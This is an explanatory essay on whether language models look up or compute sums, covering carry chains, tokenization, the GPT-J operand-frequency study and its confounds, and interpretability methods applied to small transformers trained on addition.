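# Operand frequency and carrying in language-model addition: when models look up a sum and when they compute it

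## Looking up a sum and computing it

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large collection of text to predict what comes next. Nobody programs arithmetic into it, but a reasonably large model will continue "27 + 48 =" with 75, and researchers have been trying to establish how. The model may look up the sum, producing the answer from a stored association with that particular input or a narrow class of inputs. Or it may compute the sum, using steps that apply in the same way to inputs that never occurred in training.

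People who say a model has learned to add usually mean that training has produced an addition algorithm, not just that the model gets sums right. Such an algorithm is a single procedure, with defined intermediate values such as carries, that is correct for every pair of operands (the numbers to add) in a stated range. Two observations cast doubt on this claim. Models tend to be more accurate when the operands are common in their training text, and some of their components matter when a column carries but hardly matter when it does not. Both observations might point to a switch, a property of the input that determines which of two mechanisms produces the answer. Both also have more ordinary explanations, and telling these possibilities apart takes some knowledge of how the models work.

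### How a transformer answers "27 + 48 ="

The models are transformers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units the model operates on, which here might be 27, +, 48 and =. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which is the starting value of a running total at that token's position. Every later layer adds its output to this total, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream.

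Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads move information between positions, so they can bring information about 27 and 48 to the stream at the "=" sign, which starts with none. The MLP works on one position at a time and consists of thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream with a number, its activation, and adds a fixed list of values, multiplied by that number, to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at "=" into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. If 75 has the highest score, it is the model's most likely continuation. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, traced this flow in Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). A few heads copy the operands and the operator to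 the final position, and MLPs in the second half of the network write the answer there.

The way a tokenizer splits numbers changes the addition task. Newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of one, two or three digits, while Qwen models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026). In an example from *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), Llama 3 returns the answer to 147 + 255 as the single token 402, whereas Mistral and Gemma return 4, then 0, then 2. For 27 + 48, Llama 3 must have both digits ready when it writes 75. Mistral writes the 7 first, so it needs the carry from the units column before it has written the 5.

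A model may handle the digits of an answer separately even when it produces the answer as a single token. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that each mainly affect one digit of a three-digit answer.

Some older models, including GPT-3 and GPT-J, split numbers less regularly. Their tokenizers build tokens from the character strings that occur most often. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) gives the example of 710, which may have its own token while 711 does not. Frequency can therefore have an effect before the network does any computation, because the tokenizer keeps common numbers whole and splits rare ones into several tokens.

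### Columns and carries

In the school method, the units of 27 + 48 make 15, so one writes 5 and carries 1, and the tens make 2 + 4 + 1 = 7. Whether a column carries depends on the sum of its two digits, and there are 100 possible pairs of digits.

| Total of the two digits | Pairs out of 100 | What the column does |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 45 | Creates a carry, whatever arrives from the right |
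| Exactly 9 | 10 | Passes on a carry if one arrives, otherwise sends none |
| 8 or less | 45 | Stops any carry that arrives |

Digit pairs that sum to 9 are awkward for a model that writes from the left, because the first digit can depend on a carry from the last column. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 633331 + 266667. When told to answer directly, ChatGPT 4 was likely to reply 900,000 or some other number starting with 9, but the correct answer is 899,998. The leading digits sum to 8, the next four pairs each sum to 9, and the units sum to 8, so nothing carries. If the final 7 were a 9, the units would sum to 10. The carry would then pass through all four 9s (a carry chain) and change the first digit, five places to the left, from 8 to 9, giving 900,000.

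Random tests seldom contain such cases. Each column has a one in ten chance of summing to 9, so the four columns directly after the leading one all sum to 9 in about one of every 10,000 random sums. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016), which examined an earlier kind of network, reported that most of its decimal models became unreliable once a carry had to travel more than about six digits. Random test sums would rarely reveal this failure.

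Starting from the units removes the difficulty, because each step then needs only two digits and one carry. The carry can even be worked out from the previous column's digits and the digit just written. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) points out that when a column's digits add up to 9, a 0 in the answer means a carry came in and another goes out, while a 9 means there was no carry in or out. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), a small model learned three-digit addition perfectly from around 2,500 examples when the answers were written from the last digit to the first, and did worse when they were written in the usual order, even with more examples.

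### What a model could store

"The model has memorised it" can mean at least three things. The simplest is that the model stores a table of whole sums. Such a table has 10,000 entries for operands from 0 to 99, 10 billion for five-digit operands, a figure that *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) also gives, and about a trillion for six-digit operands.

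A rough calculation shows that a model could store a complete table of sums for two-digit operands but not for six-digit ones. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If each answer were an arbitrary fact, the table for 0 to 99 would need under 8 bits per entry and would fit into only about 21,000 parameters. The six-digit table would need about 21 bits per entry and nearly 6 trillion parameters. The six-digit sums would also have to appear in the training text. At eight or more tokens per sum, including each one once would take up over half of the 15 trillion tokens used to train a 2024 model with 8 billion parameters.

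Two early papers disagreed about whether GPT-3 looked up sums or computed them. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced the model, reported 80.2% accuracy on three-digit addition. The researchers searched the training data for 2,000 of the test sums and found 17. They also noticed that wrong answers often lacked a carried 1, and concluded that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation. They searched for only two ways of writing a sum, but overlooked formats are unlikely to explain the gap between the 0.8% of sums they found and the 80% GPT-3 answered correctly. *Exploring Generalization Ability of Pretrained Language Models on Arithmetic and Logical Reasoning* (2021) drew the opposite conclusion from one case. GPT-3 correctly answered 12345678 + 87654321 with 99999999, then gave the same answer when the second operand was 8765432. The researchers guessed that the model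 remembered a sum that is common on the internet. Both papers could be right, since GPT-3 may have computed some sums and remembered others.

A second kind of stored material is the 100 single-digit facts, such as 7 + 8 = 15. The school method uses these too, so a model that has memorised them may still be using an addition algorithm, if it combines them correctly. *Learning to Execute* (2014) described two ways a network could fail to do this. It could add column by column and ignore carries, or memorise two-digit sums and string them together. Ignoring carries gives the right answer for 3,025 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, because 55 of the 100 possible digit pairs in each column add up to 9 or less. For six-digit numbers, ignoring them gives the right answer less than 3% of the time.

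The remaining possibility is that the model combines partial patterns. Nikankin and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Suppose that for 27 + 48 one group of neurons raises the scores of the numbers from 70 to 79 and another raises the scores of numbers ending in 5. Only 75 would get a higher score from both groups. The model would then have no stored entry for 27 + 48 and would not carry a digit, but each group would still rely on a memorised association with a class of inputs. Neither "lookup" nor "computation" describes this very well, so it is more informative to establish what a model stores and how it combines the pieces.

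### Two possible switches

The frequency switch is the hypothesis that a model looks up the sums of frequent operands and computes the sums of rare ones. It predicts an accuracy gap between the two, but so do several other explanations. The model may use one procedure for all sums, which is less reliable on rare numbers because training has adjusted their representations less often. Rare numbers may be split into more tokens. Frequent numbers also tend to be easier to add. For example, adding a round number never creates a carry in the units, and round numbers seem to be common, since GPT-3's tokenizer had a separate token for nearly every three-digit multiple of ten.

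To confirm that a model switches methods according to operand frequency, researchers would have to find some components that it needs for frequent operands but not rare ones, and others that it needs for rare operands but not frequent ones. They would also want evidence that the supposed lookup skips the intermediate steps. Feeding the model a false signal that 7 + 8 produces no carry should leave the answer at 75 if the model looks up the sum, but change it to 65 if the model adds by columns.

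The carry switch is the hypothesis that sums without a carry take one route through the network and sums with a carry take another. A single addition algorithm can look like such a switch. In column addition, the same procedure adds the carry whether it is 0 or 1. Removing the component that supplies the carry makes 27 + 48 go wrong but leaves 27 + 41 right, because the carry there is 0 anyway. A component that matters only when a column carries is therefore consistent with a single algorithm. For there to be a carry switch, 27 + 41 must also depend on something that 27 + 48 does not need. Accuracy cannot settle the question, because a single algorithm may do worse on sums with carries, which have an extra step that can fail, and two separate routes can be equally reliable.

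Accuracy also changes for reasons unrelated to either hypothesis. Singh and Strouse gave GPT-3.5 sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers, and its accuracy rose from 75.6% to 97.8% when they added commas to the numbers. The operands and carries stayed the same, and the commas only made the tokenizer group the digits from the right. Other separators, such as "#", worked about as well, so the commas' familiarity was probably not the reason. The number of carries in a sum made no clear difference.

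### Looking inside the model

Evidence for or against a switch between looking up a sum and computing it has to come from the model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) surveys the study of these internals, called mechanistic interpretability. The sum 27 + 48 can illustrate all of the field's basic tools.

A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that reproduces most of its behaviour on a task. For 27 + 48, it might consist of the heads that bring both operands to the "=" sign and the neurons that raise the score of 75. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) stress that the circuit one finds depends on how one divides up the network, selects connections and measures success.

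Ablation means disabling a component to see what the model loses. Researchers either set the component's activity to zero or replace it with the average over many prompts, and the choice can affect the result. If a head supplied the carry as a number, 1 for 27 + 48 and 0 for 27 + 41, setting it to zero would spoil only 27 + 48. Replacing it with the average over a mixed set of sums would supply something like half a carry to both, and might spoil both. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that backup components sometimes take over when another component fails, which makes the disabled one look less important than it is.

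Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that a circuit keeps when everything outside it is disabled. Nikankin and colleagues calculate it from the ratio of the correct answer's logit to the highest logit of any token. If this ratio is C for the circuit, M for the full model and E with every component ablated, faithfulness is (C − E) / (M − E). For example, if the correct answer is 75 and its ratio is 1 in the full model, 0.4 with everything ablated and 0.97 in the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95. The circuit alone would still get this sum wrong, because a ratio below 1 means that another token scores higher than 75. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that such scores are highly sensitive to small changes in the ablation method. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that keeping all the outgoing connections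 of a selected component, instead of only the selected ones, can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one prompt with its activity on another. The researcher runs 27 + 48 and saves the activity, runs 27 + 41, and then runs 27 + 41 again with one component overwritten by the saved version. Without the patch, the answer is 68. A change to 78 suggests that the component conveys only the carry, 65 that it conveys only the units digit, and 75 that it conveys both. Patching in this direction tests whether the component is sufficient to produce the effect, and patching from 27 + 41 into 27 + 48 tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the two tests can disagree and that neither supports conclusions about prompts unlike those in the experiment.

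A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a quantity from the model's internal activity. To look for the carry, one would label many sums, such as 27 + 48 as "carry" and 27 + 41 as "no carry", and train the probe on the activity at the "=" sign. Success shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Both *Probing Classifiers* (2021) and the survey by Barez and colleagues urge care in interpreting such results. Addition is especially difficult to interpret because the operands determine the carry, so a sufficiently powerful probe could work it out from 27 and 48 by itself.

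A transfer test checks whether a circuit found on one group of inputs also works on another. For the carry switch, the test would extract a circuit from sums without a carry, like 27 + 41, run it on sums with a carry, like 27 + 48, and then do the reverse. The averages that replace the outputs of disabled components should come from a mixture of both groups. If they come only from sums without a carry, the replacement value for the carry is always 0, which is correct for those sums, so the extraction may leave the carry component out. The circuit would then fail on 27 + 48 even if the full model used the same algorithm for both groups.

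Bayat Makou and colleagues applied the test to frequency, but in a copying task rather than addition. They extracted 75 circuits from five small Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control group. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. The bands still appear to share a mechanism, because connections found only in one band's circuits also helped on the others, and in all but the smallest model a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that the method could detect a real switch, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from a memorised table after another. In these models, the circuits differed in function as well as structure. The method compares connections between whole heads and MLP blocks, so it could still miss a switch between groups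 of neurons inside one MLP.

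## Number frequency in the training text and GPT-J's accuracy

The claim that language models do better with common numbers goes back to experiments on GPT-J-6B, a 6-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues chose this model for *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) because its training text, an 800-gigabyte collection of English documents called the Pile, was public. They could therefore count how often a number such as 23 appeared in it, which was impossible for GPT-3. They also tested two smaller EleutherAI models trained on the same text, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B.

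The researchers reasoned that a model that has learned arithmetic should be about as accurate with 23 as with 24, whichever number is more common in its training text. But when given two solved examples, GPT-J was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying 24, the more common number, than at multiplying 23.

### The performance gap

The first operands were the numbers below 100 and the second operands were the numbers from 1 to 50, which makes 5,000 problems for each operation. The researchers asked GPT-J questions such as "What is 23 times 18?" after 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples. They repeated each test with five random choices of examples and averaged the results.

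They summarised the effect of frequency in a single figure, the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on the most frequent 10% of terms − accuracy on the least frequent 10%

In the simplest version, a term is a first operand. The accuracy for 23 is then the average over the 50 problems that begin with 23, and the gap is the difference in accuracy between the ten most frequent operands and the ten least frequent. The other two versions count how often two numbers occur within five words of each other, either both operands (23 and 18) or the first operand and the correct answer (23 and 414). GPT-J's results follow, with accuracy in percent and gaps in percentage points.

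| Operation | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Gap by first operand | Gap by both operands | Gap by operand and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0 | 5.4 | 18.0 | 20.6 | 30.8 |
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 4 | 39.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 | 83.5 |
| Multiplication | 8 | 42.9 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 86.0 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
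| Addition | 0 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 6.9 | 8.0 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 4 | 91.4 | 15.0 | 24.8 | 26.4 |
| Addition | 8 | 89.6 | 16.3 | 26.5 | 29.6 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |

The paper's best-known gaps, of over 70 points, come from multiplication and some unit conversions. For addition with two examples, the gap by first operand is 16.8 points. Addition and multiplication used the same operands with the same frequencies, so the size of the effect must depend on the operation.

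Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a multiplication gap of 77.6 points means that GPT-J solved at most 22.4% of the problems with the rarest operands. For addition, if GPT-J did no better on average with operands of middling frequency than with the most frequent ones, it must have solved between 73% and 83% of the problems with the rarest operands. GPT-J therefore either had an addition procedure that also worked for rarer operands or had stored most of their sums too.

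The gaps for pairs are larger than those for single operands whenever the prompt contains examples. Lookup would explain this, because a model can only memorise a sum if the operands and the answer have occurred together. But the way the measure works would also lead us to expect a larger gap. The figure for a single operand averages over 50 partners, easy and hard, whereas the figure for pairs can come from the easiest 500 of the 5,000 problems. Numbers that appear close together in text are probably often close in value, as in lists and page ranges. If 24 often occurs near 25, the measure counts 24 + 1, an easy problem, as a frequent one.

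### The same sums with a different gap

In another test, Razeghi and colleagues replaced "plus" with the symbol "#", so that GPT-J had to infer the operation from the examples. With 16 examples, its accuracy on the same sums fell from 88.6% to 26.2%, and the gap by first operand rose from 16.4 to 38.5 points. The gap therefore depends both on how well GPT-J adds a particular number and on how hard it is to infer the operation from the prompt.

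Unit conversions show the same pattern. Converting hours to minutes always means multiplying by 60, but GPT-J got only 42.8% of the problems right with 16 examples, and its accuracy was 80.1 points higher on numbers that often occur near "hours" than on numbers that seldom do. For years to months, accuracy was 56.7% and the gap was 58.7 points. These figures are noisy because each task has at most 100 problems, so each tenth being compared contains at most about ten. For weeks to days, the gap fell from 70.6 points with 8 examples to 22.1 with 16, while accuracy stayed at around 28%.

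Converting decades to years was the exception. With two examples, accuracy was 76.5% and the gap was 38.8 points. With four examples, accuracy was 96.7% and the gap was 2.9 points, and with sixteen, accuracy was 100% and the gap was zero. Razeghi and colleagues suggest that GPT-J could generalise here because the task only requires adding a zero to the end of the number, though they acknowledge that they may have counted the wrong thing. The result is weaker evidence of computation than it looks, because any model that answers everything correctly has a gap of zero, even one that has memorised every answer. The gap at two examples is more interesting because it shows a large frequency effect on a task with hardly any arithmetic.

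### Frequent numbers are also easy numbers

Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim. For several reasons, their correlation is not enough to conclude that GPT-J looks up frequent sums and computes rare ones.

All the operands were among the 200 most frequent numbers in the Pile, and even the least frequent had occurred millions of times. A test on inputs the model had never seen would separate lookup from computation, but none was run. GPT-J also had ample capacity to memorise the sums of the less frequent operands. A number's frequency is a poor guide to how often its sums appear, since most occurrences of 24 in English text, for example, are presumably dates, times and quantities.

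Small integers, round numbers and common dates dominate the numbers in training text, according to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026). Small and round numbers are also easier to multiply. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing and multiplying by 10 adds a zero, while 97 × 46 takes four single-digit products and several carries. A model that used the school method and made occasional mistakes would therefore do better on the frequent numbers, even if it had memorised no products.

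For addition, the link comes from carrying and can be calculated exactly. Among the numbers from 1 to 50, each final digit occurs five times. A first operand ending in 0 therefore never produces a carry from the units column, one ending in 1 does so in 10% of cases, and so on up to 90% for one ending in 9. Whether the sum reaches 100, and so has a third digit, depends on the size of the first operand.

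| First operand | Carry from the units column | Sum of 100 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 19 | 90% | 0% |
| 50 | 0% | 2% |
| 87 | 70% | 76% |
| 90 | 0% | 82% |

The number 10 is probably more common than 19, but adding 10 also requires less carrying. If the model did better on 10, that alone would not show that frequency was the reason.

How much of the gap this could explain depends on which operands rank highest and lowest in frequency. Suppose, for illustration, that the ten most frequent were 1 to 10 and the ten least frequent were 81 to 90. Each group contains every final digit once, so the units column carries in 45% of cases in both groups, and carrying from the units would explain none of the gap. But none of the sums in the frequent group reach 100, compared with 73% in the rare group. If GPT-J solved 94% of the sums below 100 and 71% of the others, its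 overall accuracy would be 88.1% and its gap 16.8 points, almost exactly as in the table. A model could therefore nearly match both figures without being sensitive to frequency.

The comparison of 24 with 23 is better evidence, because the two numbers are almost the same size and neither is round. But it is a single pair, which the researchers chose as an illustration. The comparison also concerns multiplication, and multiples of 24 may be unusually familiar because a day has 24 hours.

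A fairer test for addition would compare first operands below 50 that share a final digit, such as 12, 22, 32 and 42. With second operands from 1 to 50, all four produce a carry from the units column in 20% of cases, and none of their sums reach 100. Carrying therefore could not explain any difference in accuracy between them. The answers would still differ in size, but much less than in the original comparison. The test would require no new training, since the models and the Pile are public.

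### The controls in the published version

Razeghi and colleagues revised the experiment for the December 2022 conference version, *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Numerical Reasoning*. Both operands now ranged from 0 to 99, which gave 10,000 problems per operation, and they calculated the gap for single operands from all problems with the number in either position. They also changed how they separated numbers from the surrounding text when counting. With two examples in the prompt, multiplication accuracy was 25.5% with a gap of 69.2 points, and addition accuracy was 80.6% with a gap of 29.2 points.

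The larger addition gap is hard to interpret, because about half of the sums now reached 100, up from a quarter, and the newly included second operands were probably also less frequent. With 16 examples, the gap was 17.9 points, close to the original 16.4. In the first version, the addition gap by operand and answer grew from 21.9 to 31.0 points as the number of examples rose from 2 to 16, but in the published version it fell from 44.5 to 22.4. The researchers had taken growing gaps as a further sign that patterns in the training text were guiding the model, but for addition the trend did not hold in both versions.

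The published version adds a control for memorisation. GPT-J was more accurate on problems whose two operands and answer had often occurred together, as one would expect if it had memorised some of them whole. Razeghi and colleagues treated the combinations with the highest average accuracy, over 85%, as probably memorised and removed them. Accuracy on the remaining problems still depended strongly on operand frequency, so they concluded that the effect goes beyond pure memorisation.

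This control weakens the case that GPT-J switches between lookup and computation depending on operand frequency. If operand frequency matters even for problems that GPT-J has not memorised, then an accuracy gap between frequent and rare operands is not in itself a sign of lookup. The filter is crude, though, because a reliable procedure also produces high accuracy, so the researchers may have removed sums that GPT-J had computed.

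They considered another explanation, that GPT-J can do the arithmetic but does not represent the rarer numbers well enough to apply it. They doubted this because the model had seen even the rarest operands millions of times, and they argued that a model that fails to recognise numbers lacks numerical reasoning anyway. The distinction does matter for whether the model looks up or computes a sum, because a single procedure with imprecise inputs involves no switch between the two. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, give the explanation some support. In a range of open models, they used a suitable probe to read a number's value almost perfectly from its embedding, the model's initial list of numbers for the token. The remaining imprecision explained a large share of the models' errors in elementary arithmetic,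 and adjusting the embeddings to fit the pattern the probe had found reduced the errors. These results leave open whether the imprecise embeddings belong to the rarer numbers.

Poor recognition can hardly be the main reason for GPT-J's multiplication gap. The model needs to recognise 87 both to add it and to multiply it, and it seems to have added the rarest operands correctly about three-quarters of the time.

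Razeghi and colleagues varied the examples, the model and the way of counting, and they tried to exclude memorised answers. They did not match operands for size, roundness or carrying, and they did not change the training text or look inside the model. They acknowledge that confounders may remain, and they recommend experiments that intervene during training. They also argue that a gap of zero may be necessary, though not sufficient, for saying that a model can reason. That seems too strict for a gap measured this way, because an addition algorithm that sometimes fails to carry would also show a gap.

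### Pythia and the growth of the gap

EleutherAI repeated the test on its next family of models. *Pythia* (2023) describes these models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. EleutherAI saved copies of each model at many points in training, so it could count how often a number had appeared in the training text before each copy was saved. The operands were the same as in the first GPT-J experiment.

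The multiplication gap widened during training, mainly in the larger models. With four examples, it rose from 13.2 to 75.6 points in the largest model between training steps 13,000 and 143,000, but only from 7.8 to 12.8 in the model with 1 billion parameters. *Pythia* calls the correlation an emergent property of larger models. A simpler description is that the small models got almost everything wrong, which left little room for a gap, and the larger ones learned to multiply the frequent operands first.

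This confirms the correlation in new models but does not test the explanation. The Pythia models were also trained on the Pile, so the frequent numbers were the same small, round ones. The reported design also does not control for carrying.

Two related studies found no clear effect of frequency, but neither tested addition. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found no significant relationship between the Pythia models' outputs on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and the frequency of matching phrases in the Pile. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) found no consistent advantage for frequent numbers in models that convert text into vectors. It estimated frequency indirectly, from the size of each number's embedding, so its groups of frequent and infrequent numbers may not have differed as much as intended.

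### Newer models

There appears to be no later replication of the GPT-J test that controls for carries. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (Marques, Cesar and colleagues, 2026) lists operand frequency among the confounds to address in tests of numerical answers, but it presents a method and no results.

The GPT-J experiment used only numbers below 100, which newer models add almost perfectly, so a replication would now have little to measure. Baeumel and colleagues report addition accuracies of 100% for Llama 3, 99% for OLMo 2 7B and 98.5% for Gemma 2 9B on their test sums. Even if all of Gemma's errors fell on the rarest tenth of the operands, the accuracy gap between rare and common operands could not exceed 15 points. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies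 between 97.7% and 99.6% for two-digit operands and lower accuracies for four and six digits. High accuracy does not show that newer models compute these sums, because a memorised table would be just as accurate.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models from 2024 and 2025 to add random pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits. A random 20-digit number has almost certainly never occurred in any training text, so random operands of that length all have the same frequency, zero, and a model cannot look up their sum in a memorized table. The models solved many of these problems but became less accurate as the numbers grew longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model shifted one number sideways before adding. In the other, it got the carry wrong in a column that totalled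 9 or 10, on either side of the threshold for carrying.

The carrying errors looked largely independent of one another. A column is borderline if its total, including the incoming carry, is 9 or 10. If a model gets each borderline column wrong with probability p, it should solve a problem with n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. In random sums, 19% of columns are borderline, so a 50-digit sum has between nine and ten on average. At an error rate of 1% per column, these alone would spoil about 9% of the sums. A single procedure that sometimes fails is enough to explain such a decline. However, Bie and colleagues did not analyse frequency, and the models might still handle common three-digit groups better than rare ones.

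The familiarity of the format still matters. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the accuracy of one version of the model fell from 81.6% to 22.7% when it had to write the answer from the last digit to the first. That order makes carrying easier, but it is rare in ordinary text. The two conditions used different sums, so the difference is approximate.

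Changing the training text, as Razeghi and colleagues had recommended, gives more direct evidence about frequency. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The models first chose the name they had seen more often, then favoured a position in the question, and finally compared the actual values. When the researchers evened out how often the countries occurred, the preference for frequent names became much weaker and the correct comparison emerged earlier. Frequency was therefore a cause of the early behaviour, although selecting different texts may also have changed their subject matter. As with numbers, frequency in their data is confounded with size, because larger countries tend to be mentioned more often.

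The result applies only partly to addition. A model can often answer a comparison correctly just by choosing the more frequent name, but knowing that 24 is common does not suggest the answer to a sum. Chan and colleagues do show that a frequency effect can be a stage in learning. The same sequence of phases appeared in OLMo 2, a family of open models, but only the 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions went on to compare correctly. Even the small models that learned the task remained somewhat more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

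Larger models also seem to need less exposure to a task to learn it. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks into the training text of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters. In one task, a hundred arbitrary words stood for the numbers 0 to 99, and the model had to give the word for the last two digits of a sum. They varied how often the tasks occurred, from roughly a thousand instances per training batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks than small models did. Small models lost what they had learned from a rare task before they saw it again, because updates from common material overwrote it.

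For comparison, Huang and colleagues searched the training text for real sums of the form "x + y =" with numbers below 100. This gives a lower bound on the frequency of addition, because the search misses sums in other formats. It measures how often the model sees addition, whereas the GPT-J study measured how often it sees a particular number. The two frequencies could have similar effects. If a model learns rare operands the way it learns rare tasks, the accuracy gap between frequent and rare operands should open while it is learning the frequent ones and close once it has learned the rest. The gap grew in Pythia, and newer models add almost perfectly, which fits this account, but no one has followed a single model through both stages.

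The results on artificial sums are also evidence against treating frequency as a sign of lookup. Huang and colleagues kept half of the 10,000 pairs out of training and tested the models on that half. Only the larger models that saw the task more often went from memorising the training pairs to solving the new ones, so greater exposure led to computation in this experiment.

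## Small transformers trained only to add

The clearest examples of a learned addition algorithm come from very small transformers trained only on sums. Researchers know exactly what these models have seen, including how often each kind of carry occurred, and can test them component by component. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) started with a one-layer transformer with three attention heads that adds five-digit numbers. It reads one token per digit and writes a six-digit answer from left to right, so 11111 + 22222 gives 033333. It was trained on fewer than 2 million of the 10 billion possible sums, so it cannot be relying on a table of whole sums.

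### A model that sees three columns

The model works out each answer digit more or less separately. For the thousands digit, one head reads the two thousands digits and supplies the last digit of their sum. Another head reads the hundreds digits and detects whether they create a carry, sum to exactly 9, or do neither. The third head reads the tens digits and detects only whether they create a carry. Together, these outputs have 10 × 3 × 2 = 60 possible combinations. Quirke and Barez think the MLP has memorised the right digit for each, though they did not test this. Such a memorised table can still be part of a computation, just as memorised single-digit sums are part of the school method.

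Quirke and Barez disabled the heads one at a time by replacing each head's output with its average. On sums without carries, the model's loss (a measure of its error) rose from 0.05 to 3.7 when they disabled the head that adds the digits, but only to 0.08 when they disabled either of the other two. Those two heads supply the carry, which is 0 in these sums, so the small increase does not indicate a carry switch.

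The procedure checks for carries only in the two columns to the right of each answer digit, so the model can add 45 + 55 but not 445 + 555. In the second sum, the thousands digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens and hundreds, which both total 9. The heads working on the thousands digit detect the two 9s but don't use the units. Quirke and Barez's published pseudocode for the model gives 0 for this sum instead of 1,000.

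Such failures barely affect the model's accuracy. If the model applied the pseudocode to every digit, it would get about 1.35% of random five-digit sums wrong, which is consistent with the roughly 99% accuracy the researchers later reported. They believe the model uses a somewhat better method for the first two answer digits, but they did not work out what it is. A model can therefore get 99% of random five-digit sums right without having an algorithm for five-digit addition.

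### How the later models resolve a carry

Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) fixed the problem by adding a second layer. Their paper, *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, has since been retitled *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*. The new models are right at least 999,999 times in a million. The researchers describe the models' method in terms of four quantities, which can be illustrated with the sum 555555555 + 444444448 = 1,000,000,003. Its units digits add up to 13, and the digits in each of the other eight columns add up to 9.

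| Quantity | Definition for a column with digits a and b | Units (5 + 8) | Every other column (5 + 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit sum | Last digit of a + b | 3 | 9 |
| Column carry | 1 if a + b is 10 or more, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Column type | Creates a carry (10 or more), passes one on (exactly 9) or stops it (8 or less) | Creates | Passes on |
| Resolved carry | 1 if the column creates a carry, or if it passes one on and the resolved carry to its right is 1; otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 |

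Each answer digit is the last digit of the total obtained by adding the column's digit sum and the resolved carry from the column to its right. Here the units give 3, the next eight columns each have a digit sum of 9 plus a carry of 1 and so give 0, and the carry out of the leftmost column becomes the leading 1. The column carry is not strictly necessary, because the column type already contains it.

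Because the model writes from the left, it has to resolve the whole chain before it writes the leading 1.

### The components that add 55555 + 44448

A shorter sum of the same kind is easier to follow, because Quirke and colleagues traced the calculation through the individual components of a five-digit model. In 55,555 + 44,448 = 100,003, the units again total 13 and each of the other columns totals 9. The table lists what the MLPs and the first-layer heads (numbered 0, 1 and 2) contribute as the model reads and writes each token.

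| Token just read | Heads | What they contribute | Answer digits that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (hundreds) | 1 | Hundreds total 9, so they pass on a carry | 1st and 2nd |
| 4 (tens) | 1 | Tens total 9, so they pass on a carry | 1st to 3rd |
| 8 (units) | 1 | Units create a carry, which the tens pass on | 1st to 4th |
| = | 1 | Thousands total 9 and pass on the carry from below | 1st |
| = | 2 | Ten-thousands total 9, so the first digit is 1 | 1st |
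| 1 | 0 and 2 | Digit sum 9, which becomes 0 with the carry | 2nd |
| 0 | 0 and 2 | Digit sum 9, which becomes 0 with the carry | 3rd |
| 0 | 0 and 2; 1 | Digit sum 9; carry from the tens | 4th |
| 0 | 0 and 2; 1 | Digit sum 9; carry from the units | 5th |
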